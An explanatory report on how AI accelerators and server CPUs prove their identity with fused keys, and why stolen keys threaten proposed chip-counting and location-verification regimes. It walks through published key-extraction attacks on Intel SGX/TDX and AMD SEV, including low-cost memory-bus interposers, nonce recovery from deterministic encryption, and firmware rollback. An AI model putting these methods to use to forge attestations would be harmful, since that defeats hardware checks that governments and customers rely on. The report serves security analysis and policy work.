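# Stolen chip keys and their revocation: what they mean for counting AI accelerators

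## What secret identifies a chip, and why would a count of chips rely on it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for training or running AI models. In data centres it is usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), most often from Nvidia. A leading developer may use more than 100,000 of these to train a model, and only a handful of companies can design or manufacture them. That makes accelerators attractive to anyone who wants an outside check on AI development, through export controls or, eventually, a treaty. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that chips are physical objects, while data and algorithms are easy to copy, and that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. It might therefore be possible to count them.

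Each modern accelerator receives a unique secret number during manufacture, which it can use to answer queries in a way that supposedly nothing else can. Several proposals would use these answers to count, locate or license accelerators. Counting them this way would be faster than sending people to inspect buildings all over the world. The proposals work as long as the secret stays inside the chip, but attackers have already extracted comparable secrets from Intel and AMD processors and from dedicated security chips.

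### Keys, signatures and fuses

The cryptography is the kind that protects ordinary secure websites. A device generates two linked numbers, a private key $sk$ and a public key $pk$. The holder of the private key can compute a signature on any message, $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, m)$. Anyone with the public key can then run $\mathrm{Verify}(pk, m, \sigma)$, which succeeds only if that private key produced that signature on that exact message. Nobody knows a practical way to compute $sk$ from $pk$, so the public key can be given to everyone. The verifier, meaning whoever checks the signature (such as a customer, manufacturer, government or inspectorate), never has to learn the private key.

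A chip has to keep its secret where it will survive a power cut and nobody can overwrite it, usually in a bank of fuses. These are bits on the die that the factory can set once and nobody can reset. Fuses also hold version counters. A security version number goes up when the manufacturer fixes a security flaw in a component, to distinguish patched firmware (the low-level code that runs the chip) from older firmware.

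Chips generally don't use the fused secret for every purpose. They derive further keys from it, $k = \mathrm{KDF}(s, x)$, where $s$ is the root secret, $x$ is some other input and KDF is a one-way function. The same inputs always give the same key, and a different $x$ gives an unrelated key. A thief who steals $k$ cannot recover $s$ from it. However, anyone who has $s$ can compute the key for any $x$ they know.

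It also matters how many chips contain the same secret. A device key is unique to one chip, while a shared key is in many chips, sometimes a whole product generation. A secret's reach (engineers often call it the blast radius) is the number of chips whose identity or secrets are compromised if that secret leaks.

The root of trust is the part of the chip that every other security check depends on. It is usually a small piece of boot code in read-only memory plus a secret. The boot code runs first and checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware, which checks the piece after that, and so on. Nothing checks the boot code itself, and nobody can patch it after the chip has left the factory.

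### One challenge to an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia has published overviews of how the H100, a data-centre GPU from its Hopper generation, proves its identity, but they omit many details that outsiders have had to reconstruct. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, did this on a server with eight H100s. They instrumented the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver, intercepted the certificates and reports passing through it, and compared what they saw with Nvidia's patents. Some of their account is still inference. For instance, an Nvidia talk and the patents name different security processors on the GPU as the one that handles attestation.

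At the factory, Nvidia burns a different Device Identity Key into the fuses of each H100 GPU. As far as Gu and colleagues can tell, only one small processor on the chip, called SEC2, can read the key.

Each time the GPU starts, it takes measurements of its firmware. Each measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the code changes. The GPU combines its fused secret with some of these measurements to derive a second key pair, the Attestation Key. If the firmware covered by those measurements changes, the GPU derives a different Attestation Key.

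The verifier then sends its challenge, a random number it has never used before. The GPU replies with an attestation, which is a signed statement about its identity and the firmware it runs. On the H100, the attestation contains 64 measurement records and some version information, all signed with the Attestation Key. The GPU has to sign the random number too, since otherwise someone could pass the check by replaying an old reply.

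The verifier uses certificates to establish whose key made the signature. A certificate is a signed statement that a given public key belongs to a given party, and the verifier follows five of them from the GPU's key up to Nvidia's.

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signs it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation Certificate | the GPU | this GPU's Device Identity Key |
| Device Identity Certificate | the GPU | Nvidia's provisioning authority |
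| Provisioner Certificate | Nvidia's driver | the authority in the Model Certificate |
| Model Certificate | Nvidia's driver | Nvidia's root |
| Root Certificate | Nvidia's driver | itself |

The driver runs on a machine that may be hostile, so the verifier discards the root certificate that the driver supplies and uses its own copy. It checks each link in the certificate chain and queries an online Nvidia service to see whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Revocation is a published decision that a key or certificate must no longer be accepted. If the chain is valid, the verifier checks the signature on the report, fetches Nvidia's signed list of correct measurements for that firmware and driver version, and compares the report's measurements with the list. The GPU fails if any measurement doesn't match.

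Nvidia built all this for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a GPU in someone else's data centre and wants to keep code and data secret even from the operator. The code and data are protected inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for this protection to hold are called the trusted computing base (TCB). An H100's TCB includes the Intel or AMD CPU next to it, because the GPU's protection only works in combination with a TEE on that CPU. Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package and probe the wiring inside. Gu and colleagues describe such attacks as technically hard and quite likely to ruin the chip.

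### What a counting regime would ask

The simplest way to count chips is to keep a register of them, their owners and their locations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which owners declare their chips and where they keep them to a central regulator, and the entry is updated with every sale. The paper rates this as highly feasible and possible in under a year.

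Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose a register of chips for an international agreement. Their mechanism, flexHEG, would put a second, auditable processor next to each accelerator to check that its use keeps to agreed rules, inside an enclosure that shows or resists tampering. They want the register so that inspectors can pick chips at random and check them for tampering, so that a violation can be traced to an owner, and so that nobody can secretly stockpile chips that lack the mechanism. For chips already in the field, they suggest a census from manufacturers' records. They say a register would be unnecessary only if the devices were perfectly tamper-proof and could always block a violation, and if chips without the mechanism were no concern. They don't expect these conditions to be met when anyone first relies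 on flexHEG.

A register alone only records declarations, and a single inspection does little to confirm them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts a reported case of 2,400 smuggled AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered the chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors, and then shipped them to China. On the day of the visit, the chips were where they had been declared to be. Catching this kind of smuggling requires frequent, cheap checks, which in practice have to be remote, and a remote check needs something that only the chip can supply.

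Hence the interest in the fused key. A regime would want four things from each answer.

The chip should be genuine, and the certificate chain up to the manufacturer's root is the evidence for that. It should also be unique, meaning that one chip cannot account for two entries in the register. For this, the regime relies on every chip having a different device key, and would in effect count distinct keys. The licensing scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe also relies on uniqueness, since each licence names one chip's fixed identifier so that an owner cannot buy one licence and use it for a whole rack.

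The method most often proposed for checking that a chip is at the location listed in the register is a timed challenge. A server in a known location sends the chip a number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay $\Delta t$. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance is at most $c\,\Delta t/2$. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that whatever signed it is within 1,500 kilometres, and probably much nearer, because real networks are slower than light. This cannot give a street address, but it can show that a chip is not in China. CNAS thought that Nvidia's attestation interface for the H100 might already contain the core functions needed for such "pings", and cites an estimate of under $1 million for a software-only version. O'Gara and colleagues point out that if the regulator converts delay to distance using typical internet speeds instead of the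 speed of light, an owner with a private fibre line or a satellite link can make a chip look closer than it is.

The chip should also be running the required firmware, because the firmware would contain the limits and meters. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes a hardened security module on every high-end data-centre chip that blocks the chip from operating unless its firmware is valid and up to date. The module could also require a current operating licence, which raises the separate question of who has the power to disable other people's chips.

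### Holding the key and being the chip

All four answers depend on a signature. A valid signature shows that someone holds the key, but not that the chip is present. In normal use, holding the key implies having the chip, because the key is supposed to exist only in one set of fuses. Anyone who copies the key can sign without the chip, and the verifier cannot tell the difference.

O'Gara and colleagues explain how this applies to location checks. If an owner can read a chip's private key and load it onto another chip that runs the same protocol, the second chip can answer pings from the permitted country while the first one works somewhere else. The measured delays would be accurate, but they would show the location of the second chip instead of the first. They conclude that location checks require keys that the chip's owner cannot read.

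With Nvidia's chain, a stolen Device Identity Key would let someone fake more than a chip's location. The key signs the Attestation Certificate, so anyone with a copy could certify an attestation key they had made and use it to sign a report listing the firmware the verifier expects. Every certificate above the forged one would still be authentic. The only remaining safeguard would be the revocation check, which helps only after someone has noticed the theft.

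In a milder attack that involves no theft, a machine can forward the verifier's challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere and return its reply. Researchers who attacked Intel's attestation borrowed a genuine Nvidia attestation in a roughly similar way. Unlike using a copied key, forwarding adds a delay that a ping may detect, and it requires a real chip for every identity claimed, so the total stays correct even if the recorded locations are wrong.

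The obvious remedy is to revoke the old key and re-key the chip, which means giving it a new key that holders of the old one cannot derive. Intel has a standing process, called TCB recovery, for issuing new keys and certificates after it patches a flaw. How well re-keying works depends on which secret leaked. If the thief has the root secret, and the chip derives its new key from that secret and a public version number, the thief can derive the new key too.

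An owner's chance of extracting a key depends partly on what manufacturers designed the chip's protections to stop. O'Gara and colleagues observe that chip security has mostly been meant to protect the user's data from outsiders, whereas a counting regime has to guard against the user, who holds the hardware and may have a government's support. CNAS similarly noted in January 2024 that companies do not typically design commercial versions of these mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. It estimated that leading firms could build adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) includes a design requirement that data storage be confidential enough that nobody can falsify a device's claims with a stolen key. That requirement is for future hardware and has little bearing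 on the H100s already installed.

### Practice in late 2026

The nearest thing to a working count is a commercial tool, Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025 and made generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on the customer's server collects read-only data about the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's own introduction describes the tool as a way to inventory a fleet and monitor its health, with an integrity check that uses the company's remote attestation service and reference measurements, which is broadly the mechanism described above.

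However, Nvidia's installation notes restrict attestation in Fleet Intelligence to the Blackwell generation and newer. Hopper GPUs can join without it. So although an H100 has a fused key and a full certificate chain, its entry in the inventory relies only on a report from software running on its owner's server. That report is much weaker evidence than a signature from the chip, and someone could falsify it without a stolen key.

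On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made the tool mandatory for some customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that certain overseas cloud providers that specialise in AI must now use it to verify which chips they have, and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery. The company says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, about as many as one frontier developer might use for a single training run.

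TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no procedure for enforcing the requirement and no penalty for refusing. TecnoAndroid found neither a start date nor a precise method for establishing location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) does describe a method, which combines server data with communication delay. If that is right, Nvidia is already using something like the timed ping, but confirmation from Nvidia would help.

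Legislation may soon follow. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the Chip Security Act, which members of the US Congress introduced in May 2025, would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI processors and to notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes a draft that allows for facility inspections, company attestations, or location pings from the chips. Only the pings would use a key in the chip, because the attestations are statements from management rather than cryptographic attestations.

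Whether the pings are practical is disputed, at least publicly. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. He has nothing from them in writing, and Newsroom America reports that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

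The bill is close to becoming law. In *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Eastland reports that House and Senate leaders had agreed by early December 2026 to attach it to the annual defence bill, and that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval it needed for inclusion. People familiar with the talks told her that the text had changed very little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

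## How were attestation keys taken from Intel SGX and TDX?

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors several times since 2018 and published enough detail to compare the attacks. These processors are CPUs, but they prove their identity in much the same way as an H100 accelerator does, and the H100's confidential computing relies on a CPU of this kind.

Intel sells two TEEs. The older one, Software Guard Extensions (SGX), protects part of a program, called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's data whenever it leaves the chip, and no other software on the machine, including the operating system, is supposed to be able to read it. Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) protects a whole virtual machine. *πCreds* (2026) notes that this makes it practical to run existing software inside a TEE without rewriting it.

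### The enclave that vouches for the rest

*Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025) explains how Intel's keys are related. Intel employees wrote the paper, and Intel first published it in March 2021. Intel burns a root secret called the Provisioning Root Key into the fuses of each processor and keeps a copy. The processor derives a device key, the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), from this secret and the security versions of the components in the trusted computing base (TCB). Intel can compute the same PCK from its copy and publish a certificate for it. A server with several processors needs one identity for the whole machine, so the processors generate common root keys in the field, and a registration service certifies the PCK derived from them.

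Most of the signing happens in software, in a few special enclaves that Intel writes and signs. One, the Quoting Enclave, creates an attestation key and uses it to sign quotes, Intel's word for attestations. Another, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), uses the PCK to certify the Quoting Enclave's key. A verifier therefore follows the chain from the quote to the attestation key, then to the PCK, and then to Intel.

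SGX and TDX both rely on the PCE (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026, *TEE.fail*), which makes it a single point of failure. Anyone with a machine's PCK can bypass the Quoting Enclave and certify their own attestation key, just as a thief could certify one with an H100's Device Identity Key. They can then sign any claim about an SGX enclave or a TDX virtual machine, whether or not it exists.

However, the PCK is more exposed than the H100's identity key. As far as Gu and colleagues could tell, only one small processor inside the H100 can read the identity key. On an Intel server, a program running on the main CPU holds the PCK. While that program runs, its data passes through the CPU's caches and out to ordinary memory modules in slots on the motherboard.

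### Leaks inside the processor: Foreshadow and SGAxe

The first attack exploited the way modern processors execute instructions before establishing whether the program is allowed to run them. If it isn't, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its caches, and a careful attacker can deduce the data from them.

*Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018) used a bug in this mechanism to read enclave data from the CPU's cache, where it is unencrypted. The attack needed only software and did not necessarily require control of the operating system. It worked on Intel's own enclaves, including the ones that handle attestation, and the researchers say the attestation keys they extracted affect millions of devices. They reported the attack to Intel in January 2018, according to Security Boulevard's *New Foreshadow Vulnerabilities Defeat Memory Defenses on Intel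 CPUs* (2018). Intel's security team then found two more variants, which affected operating systems and the software that runs virtual machines.

An update could close this leak. A blog post by Anjuna, a company that sells SGX software, quotes the researchers describing Foreshadow as an implementation bug that left SGX's architecture sound. Intel released new microcode (low-level code inside the CPU that the manufacturer can replace) and built protections into later processors.

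An update helps only if someone installs it and the verifier requires it. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* describes the case of PowerDVD, a Blu-ray player program that used SGX to hide disc decryption keys from viewers. Few viewers would update their computer's firmware to watch a film, so the service accepted machines that Intel's attestation reported as out of date. The researchers ran Foreshadow on an unpatched Core i7 processor, extracted its attestation keys, and got PowerDVD's servers to send the decryption keys to a fake enclave. They also found that computer makers took almost two months to ship fixes for six common SGX flaws.

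In 2020, *SGAxe*, by van Schaik, Kwong and Genkin, showed that attacks could still succeed on a fully updated processor. The researchers attacked a Core i9 desktop processor that had Intel's latest microcode and every published countermeasure, and that Intel's attestation server had just rated trustworthy. Intel's earlier fixes overwrote the processor buffers known to leak, but the researchers could move secret data back into a buffer afterward.

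The researchers wanted the attestation key used in Intel's older attestation scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). An Intel enclave encrypts this key and gives it to the operating system to store on disk, so whoever runs the machine already has the encrypted key and needs only the sealing key to decrypt it. The Quoting Enclave recreates the sealing key in memory each time it needs to sign something, then immediately wipes it. The researchers read the sealing key before it was wiped. About 84% of the bytes they recovered were correct, and because the key's expanded form is highly redundant, an ordinary laptop could correct the rest within seconds.

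The researchers forged a quote for an enclave whose identity field read "This enclave should not be trusted", and Intel's server replied that the quote was OK. They also loaded the stolen key onto a different computer, which the server had been rejecting because of a flaw in the computer's built-in graphics. The server then accepted that computer as the machine the key came from. O'Gara and colleagues worry about this kind of substitution in location checks, and here it was carried out on commercial hardware.

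EPID made the theft of a key more damaging than the loss of one machine. It is a group signature scheme, which lets a verifier confirm that some member of a group signed. In its fully anonymous mode, the verifier cannot tell which member signed or whether two signatures came from the same machine, so an attacker with one stolen key can impersonate any number of the millions of processors in the group. Intel did not recommend this mode by default, and a counting regime could hardly use the mode anyway, because a verifier could not tell how many machines had signed even if every signature were honest.

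The researchers told Intel in October 2019, and Intel scheduled the microcode fix for 9 June 2020. As with Foreshadow, the fix stops new leaks, but dealing with a key that somebody has already copied requires TCB recovery.

### Why encrypted server memory gives away equal values

The attacks of 2025 didn't need a bug. They used a property of Intel's memory encryption that Intel chose deliberately and documented.

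On the desktop and laptop chips that first had SGX, the encryption of a block of memory depended on a version number as well as on the block's address. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) gives the scheme as

$$C = P \oplus \mathrm{AES}_K(a \,\|\, v)$$

where $P$ is the data, $a$ is its address, $v$ is a 64-bit version number and $K$ is a key that never leaves the processor. The version number changes with every write, so the same data looks different each time the processor stores it. A tree of checks over the version numbers also allowed the processor to notice if anyone altered the memory (integrity protection) or put back an old copy of it (replay protection).

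Server chips use a mode called AES-XTS, which drops the version number:

$$C = E_K(a, P)$$

This encryption is deterministic, so if the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, it produces the same ciphertext both times. Someone watching the memory cannot decrypt anything directly, but can see when a value repeats. Repeats are harmless when the value is one of $2^{128}$ possibilities, but when it is one of only 16, the watcher can compile a dictionary of the 16 ciphertexts and look up each new one as it appears.

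Intel gave up the stronger scheme because it didn't scale. Cloud customers wanted to put entire applications into enclaves, but the tree of checks used storage and memory bandwidth, since the processor had to fetch several levels of it along with the data. According to Johnson and colleagues, each further level multiplies the amount of protected memory by eight. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel wanted to go from 512 MB to 1 TB, a factor of 2,048. That would have taken about four more levels, each of which slows memory down.

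Johnson and colleagues still credit the server version with confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against software attacks, thanks to some additional checks. Against hardware attacks, it no longer has integrity or replay protection, and the encryption protects confidentiality only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. A device on the memory bus that records every write breaks that condition. Intel had therefore described the weakness more than four years before anyone published a key extracted through it.

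It still isn't obvious that seeing repeats would reveal a signing key, which is far too long to look up in a dictionary. The route goes through the arithmetic of the signature. To sign a message with hash $h$, an elliptic-curve scheme picks a fresh secret number $q$, computes a public value $r$ from it, and outputs $r$ together with

$$t = q^{-1}(h + r d) \bmod n$$

where $d$ is the private key and $n$ is a public constant. Anyone who learns $q$ for even one signature can rearrange this to get $d = (tq - h)\,r^{-1} \bmod n$. The processor computes $r$ by working through $q$ a few bits at a time, and for each small group of bits it picks one entry from a short table of prepared values. The number of possible entries is small, so their ciphertexts fit in a dictionary, and the sequence of entries spells out $q$. Programmers often write such code to be "constant-time", so that neither its speed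 nor the addresses it uses depend on the secret. This doesn't help here, because it is the stored values that give the secret away. Chuang and colleagues needed only a single signing operation to obtain Intel's key.

### WireTap and TEE.fail

Both attacks use an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker watch the traffic. Lee, Jung and colleagues had already spied on enclaves this way in 2020, in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, though they read the unencrypted addresses rather than the data. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an attack cost of around $170,000. Such figures had reassured operators of systems built on TEEs, who often argued that physical attacks required well-equipped laboratories.

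WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue, brought the cost below $1,000 by using second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. It worked on third-generation Xeon servers, which use DDR4 memory, and extracted the SGX attestation key used in Intel's newer attestation scheme for data centres. The attack took under 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. At about the same time, a group at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published Battering RAM. Its interposer interferes with the memory instead of only observing it, by making two addresses lead to the same physical location. This gives the attacker access to enclave data.

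TDX runs on servers that use DDR5 memory, the faster successor to DDR4. TEE.fail, which became public on 28 October 2025, extended the listening attack to these servers. The Hacker News (2025) credits it to Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix. Chuang and colleagues again spent under $1,000. They built the interposer with tweezers and simple soldering irons, and recorded the traffic with outdated logic analysers that weren't designed for the job. They used fifth-generation Xeon machines, and Intel lists the fourth generation and Xeon 6 as affected too.

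The attacker also has to control the operating system, partly because the equipment can monitor only one of the server's 16 memory channels. Wombatech (2025) describes the attack as taking three minutes. That presumably excludes the time needed to fit the interposer and certainly excludes the research, but neither would be much of an obstacle for someone who owns a building full of identical servers. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), a paper about AMD's processors, says that attacks on memory generally require less of the attacker than fault injection, which means disturbing a chip electrically to cause an error the attacker can exploit.

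TEE.fail extracted the PCK itself, which is one step higher in the chain than the key WireTap extracted. The machine it came from had the status "UpToDate", the best a machine can get. A verifier determines this status by comparing the machine's security versions with Intel's current list, and it means that no known fix is missing. The forged quotes also received this status, so a verifier who rejected every unpatched machine would still have accepted them. The researchers could produce these quotes on any CPU, with no TEE running.

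They tried them on real systems, mostly cryptocurrency networks, which often let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation. They showed that a malicious operator on BuilderNet, a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that handles millions of dollars a month, could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. They also attacked Secret, a network in which every participating server's enclave holds the same master key. Instead of attacking the PCK, they used the interposer to take a private key directly from the server's enclave, which gave them the master key for the whole network. Hardening the PCE would therefore not be enough, because the same attack works on any enclave that handles a secret in a similar way.

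AMD's equivalent of TDX, called SEV-SNP, has the same weakness. AMD's newest server chips, the Zen 5 generation, have a feature that stops the machine's own software from looking at encrypted memory, but it can't stop a board in the memory slot from doing so. On machines with these chips, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. Those keys belonged to the customer's software. Other attacks extracted AMD's own attestation secrets.

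### The borrowed Nvidia attestation

TEE.fail also got past Nvidia's GPU attestation, but without extracting an Nvidia device key. The researchers took a genuine report signed by a real GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own.

Confidential computing on an H100 relies on an Intel quote, which attests to the software in the protected virtual machine on the CPU, and an Nvidia report, which attests to the GPU. The GPU's report does not by itself establish whose computer the GPU is in, so the customer needs the virtual machine to correctly identify the GPU it is connected to. Once the researchers could forge the Intel quote, they could also give false information about the GPU. They did this against dstack, a toolkit from the Phala network for running applications in TDX. Two applications built on it, a tool for hosting programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language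 model, passed Nvidia's check while their workloads ran with no TEE protection.

Borrowing a GPU's attestation, like forwarding any other reply, should not change the total in a count of distinct GPUs. A customer who only wants a genuine H100 has no reason to care which one it is, but an inspectorate with a register would notice if the same GPU was used to answer for two entries. Borrowing would mislead a regime that relied on the CPU's TEE to establish where a GPU is or what it is computing.

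### Physical attacks are out of scope

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that AES-XTS memory encryption does not protect against such attacks, as its 2021 paper had stated. It does not plan to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Intel also said that fifth-generation Xeons and some Xeon 6 processors have an optional integrity mode that gives additional protection against Battering RAM's manipulation of memory addresses. That mode would do little against an interposer that only reads memory traffic, because the interposer changes nothing that an integrity check could detect. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the DDR5 attack does not change the company's position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.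 Wombatech reports that Nvidia also treats physical attacks as out of scope.

Even if Intel changed its mind, it could do little for the servers it has already sold. It told Chuang and colleagues that no microcode update can change the memory encryption engine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix needs new hardware and that waiting for it is unrealistic as of 2026. The client version of SGX, which used version numbers, did resist this class of attack, but Intel discontinued it, partly for performance reasons.

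The exclusion is defensible for the intended customers of these products. A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company is mainly worried about hackers, other tenants and perhaps a rogue administrator working remotely. The cloud company guards its data centers, has a reputation to lose, and would gain little by soldering boards into its own servers to steal a customer's data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a TEE as separating the party that runs the chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. Intel's and AMD's products achieve this separation if the party running the chip attacks only with software.

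In a counting regime, the chip's operator is the suspect. It legitimately has the physical access and control of the operating system that TEE.fail requires. It can practise on spare machines for as long as it likes, and the equipment costs a small fraction of the price of one data-centre GPU. The site's guards work for the operator, so they won't prevent the attack. An unannounced inspection might find an interposer installed, but the operator needs it only while taking the key, and the key keeps working after the interposer is removed.

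Intel advises anyone relying on its attestations to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust, and says owners can show which platforms they control by identifying the certificates they hold. That works for a customer who already trusts a particular cloud company and wants to be sure of getting one of its machines, but it is circular for an inspectorate, which would be asking the chip to sign because it doesn't know where the machine is or who has opened it. Chuang and colleagues report that several cryptocurrency networks have begun to ask for separate evidence that a machine is in a secure facility, or are moving towards approving individual CPUs in places known to be safe. An inspectorate could do something similar, but it would need its own people or seals at the site. If it can monitor the servers closely enough to rule out an interposer, it can probably also count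 the accelerators.

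## How was the root secret taken from AMD's secure processor, and what did that do to its versioned keys?

In AMD's server CPUs, a small separate processor on the same chip, the AMD Secure Processor, signs with the attestation keys, which the main cores do not handle. It runs firmware that AMD has signed and works in its own private memory, so an interposer in a memory slot should never capture the keys. That is probably why, on AMD machines, TEE.fail took a customer's keys rather than AMD's own. The H100 seems to protect its device key similarly, so AMD's record is probably a better guide than Intel's to how well an accelerator would keep its key secret.

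The secure processor starts before the main cores. Its boot code, in read-only memory, loads AMD's public key from a flash chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one stored in the boot code. If they match, it uses the public key to check AMD's signature on the next piece of firmware, which later loads the part that signs attestations. The server's owner controls the flash chip and can put anything on it, so the processor's security depends on these checks. Researchers published ways around them in 2019, 2021 and 2026. After the first attack, AMD redesigned its keys so that a firmware flaw would no longer do permanent damage, but the two later attacks defeated the redesign.

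### A key that outlived its firmware

The first version of AMD's TEE, Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), encrypts each virtual machine's memory so that the cloud operator cannot read it. AMD introduced it in 2016, and it first reached servers in the EPYC processors of the Zen 1 generation, code-named Naples. Each chip proved its identity with a device key called the Chip Endorsement Key (CEK):

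$$\mathrm{CEK} = \mathrm{KDF}(s)$$

where $s$ is a secret in the chip's fuses. Nothing in the formula depends on the firmware, so a chip has the same CEK from the day it leaves the factory until the day someone scraps it.

Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019), in *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, extracted the CEKs of three EPYC processors. A flaw in how the secure processor's firmware checked signatures let them install modified SEV firmware and read the processor's private memory. On some motherboards, an attacker could install the altered firmware through the ordinary update mechanism, even remotely.

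AMD had already fixed the flaw, but the boot code accepted any firmware that AMD had ever signed with its current key. The owner of a fully patched server could reinstall the faulty version, extract the CEK and install the update again. The stolen key was still the chip's only key, and a verifier could not tell which firmware had produced a signature made with it, or whether any had. A cloud provider could claim that a customer's virtual machine had SEV's protection while running it on a computer that didn't support SEV.

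AMD told the researchers that a firmware update could lock out the faulty versions by burning fuses to change which public key the boot code accepts. Buhren and colleagues examined ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that AMD had done this. Such an update also would not have protected any CEK that someone had already copied. The researchers gave AMD the keys they had extracted so that it could revoke the certificates, although Buhren, Jacob and colleagues (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, later described the CEK as impossible to revoke.

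Buhren and colleagues suggested mixing the firmware's version number into the key derivation in future chips. Each version would then have its own key, and AMD's server would issue a separate certificate for it. AMD's next design did much the same.

### The hash chain

AMD introduced SEV-SNP with the Zen 3 generation of EPYC processors, code-named Milan, and advertised its protection against firmware rollback. SEV-SNP signs attestations with a Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK). The idea is easiest to follow for a single piece of firmware, whose security version number (SVN) can be anything from 0 to 255. The fuses supply the root seed, $s_{255}$, and a one-way hash function $H$ gives a value for every lower version:

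$$s_{i-1} = H(s_i)$$

When the chip starts, the boot code reads the SVN $v$ from the firmware's signed header, applies $H$ to the root seed $255 - v$ times, and passes the result, $s_v$, to the firmware. It then blocks access to the root seed until the chip next loses power. The firmware derives its VCEK from $s_v$.

Suppose a thief exploits a bug in version 3 and takes $s_3$. The thief can compute $s_2 = H(s_3)$, then $s_1 = H(s_2)$ and $s_0 = H(s_1)$, and can therefore sign as any of those older versions. The thief can't feasibly compute $s_5$, because $s_3 = H(H(s_5))$ and nobody knows a practical way to run $H$ backwards. If AMD fixes the bug in version 5, a verifier who insists on version 5 or later can trust this chip again, even though the thief still has $s_3$.

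A thief who holds $s_{255}$ can hash down to every version. Reaching version 3 takes 252 hashes, version 5 takes 250, and version 40 takes 215. The thief can do this for version 40 even if AMD won't release it for years. No update can restore trust in the chip, because the thief already has the key for the update.

AMD deliberately made older keys computable from newer ones. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* that AMD's key service needs time after an update to make the new certificates available, and until then the patched machine can keep signing with the old version's key. An attestation therefore lists both the version that is running and the version whose key signed it, and the verifier should set a minimum for the second. Asad and colleagues also write that knowing the finished signing key (VCEK) for one version doesn't help an attacker compute the VCEK for any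 other. That is correct, but the secure processor's firmware also handles the chain values, from which the older keys can be computed.

The real design has a chain for each of several components, including the secure processor's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the CPU's microcode. The chains are nested. If $v_0$ is the bootloader's SVN, the top of the next component's chain is

$$s_{v_0,\,255} = H(0 \,\|\, s_{v_0})$$

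where the 0 stands for a block of zeros that keeps the two chains apart. Strictly speaking, the boot code hands over this value and $s_{v_0 - 1}$ instead of $s_{v_0}$ itself, but the firmware can compute the keys for the same versions either way.

Buhren, Jacob and colleagues point out that, because of this nesting, an attacker who has broken an old bootloader can compute keys for any version of the components after it, such as bootloader 3 with microcode 255. This does no harm as long as the verifier sets a minimum version for each component separately, because the attacker cannot make bootloader 3 appear newer.

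Versioned attestation has been useful in practice. In 2025 AMD disclosed that a flaw in how its CPUs checked microcode signatures could let an administrator load malicious microcode. AMD released a fix, and customers could confirm from the attestation report that it was active on the machine they were renting.

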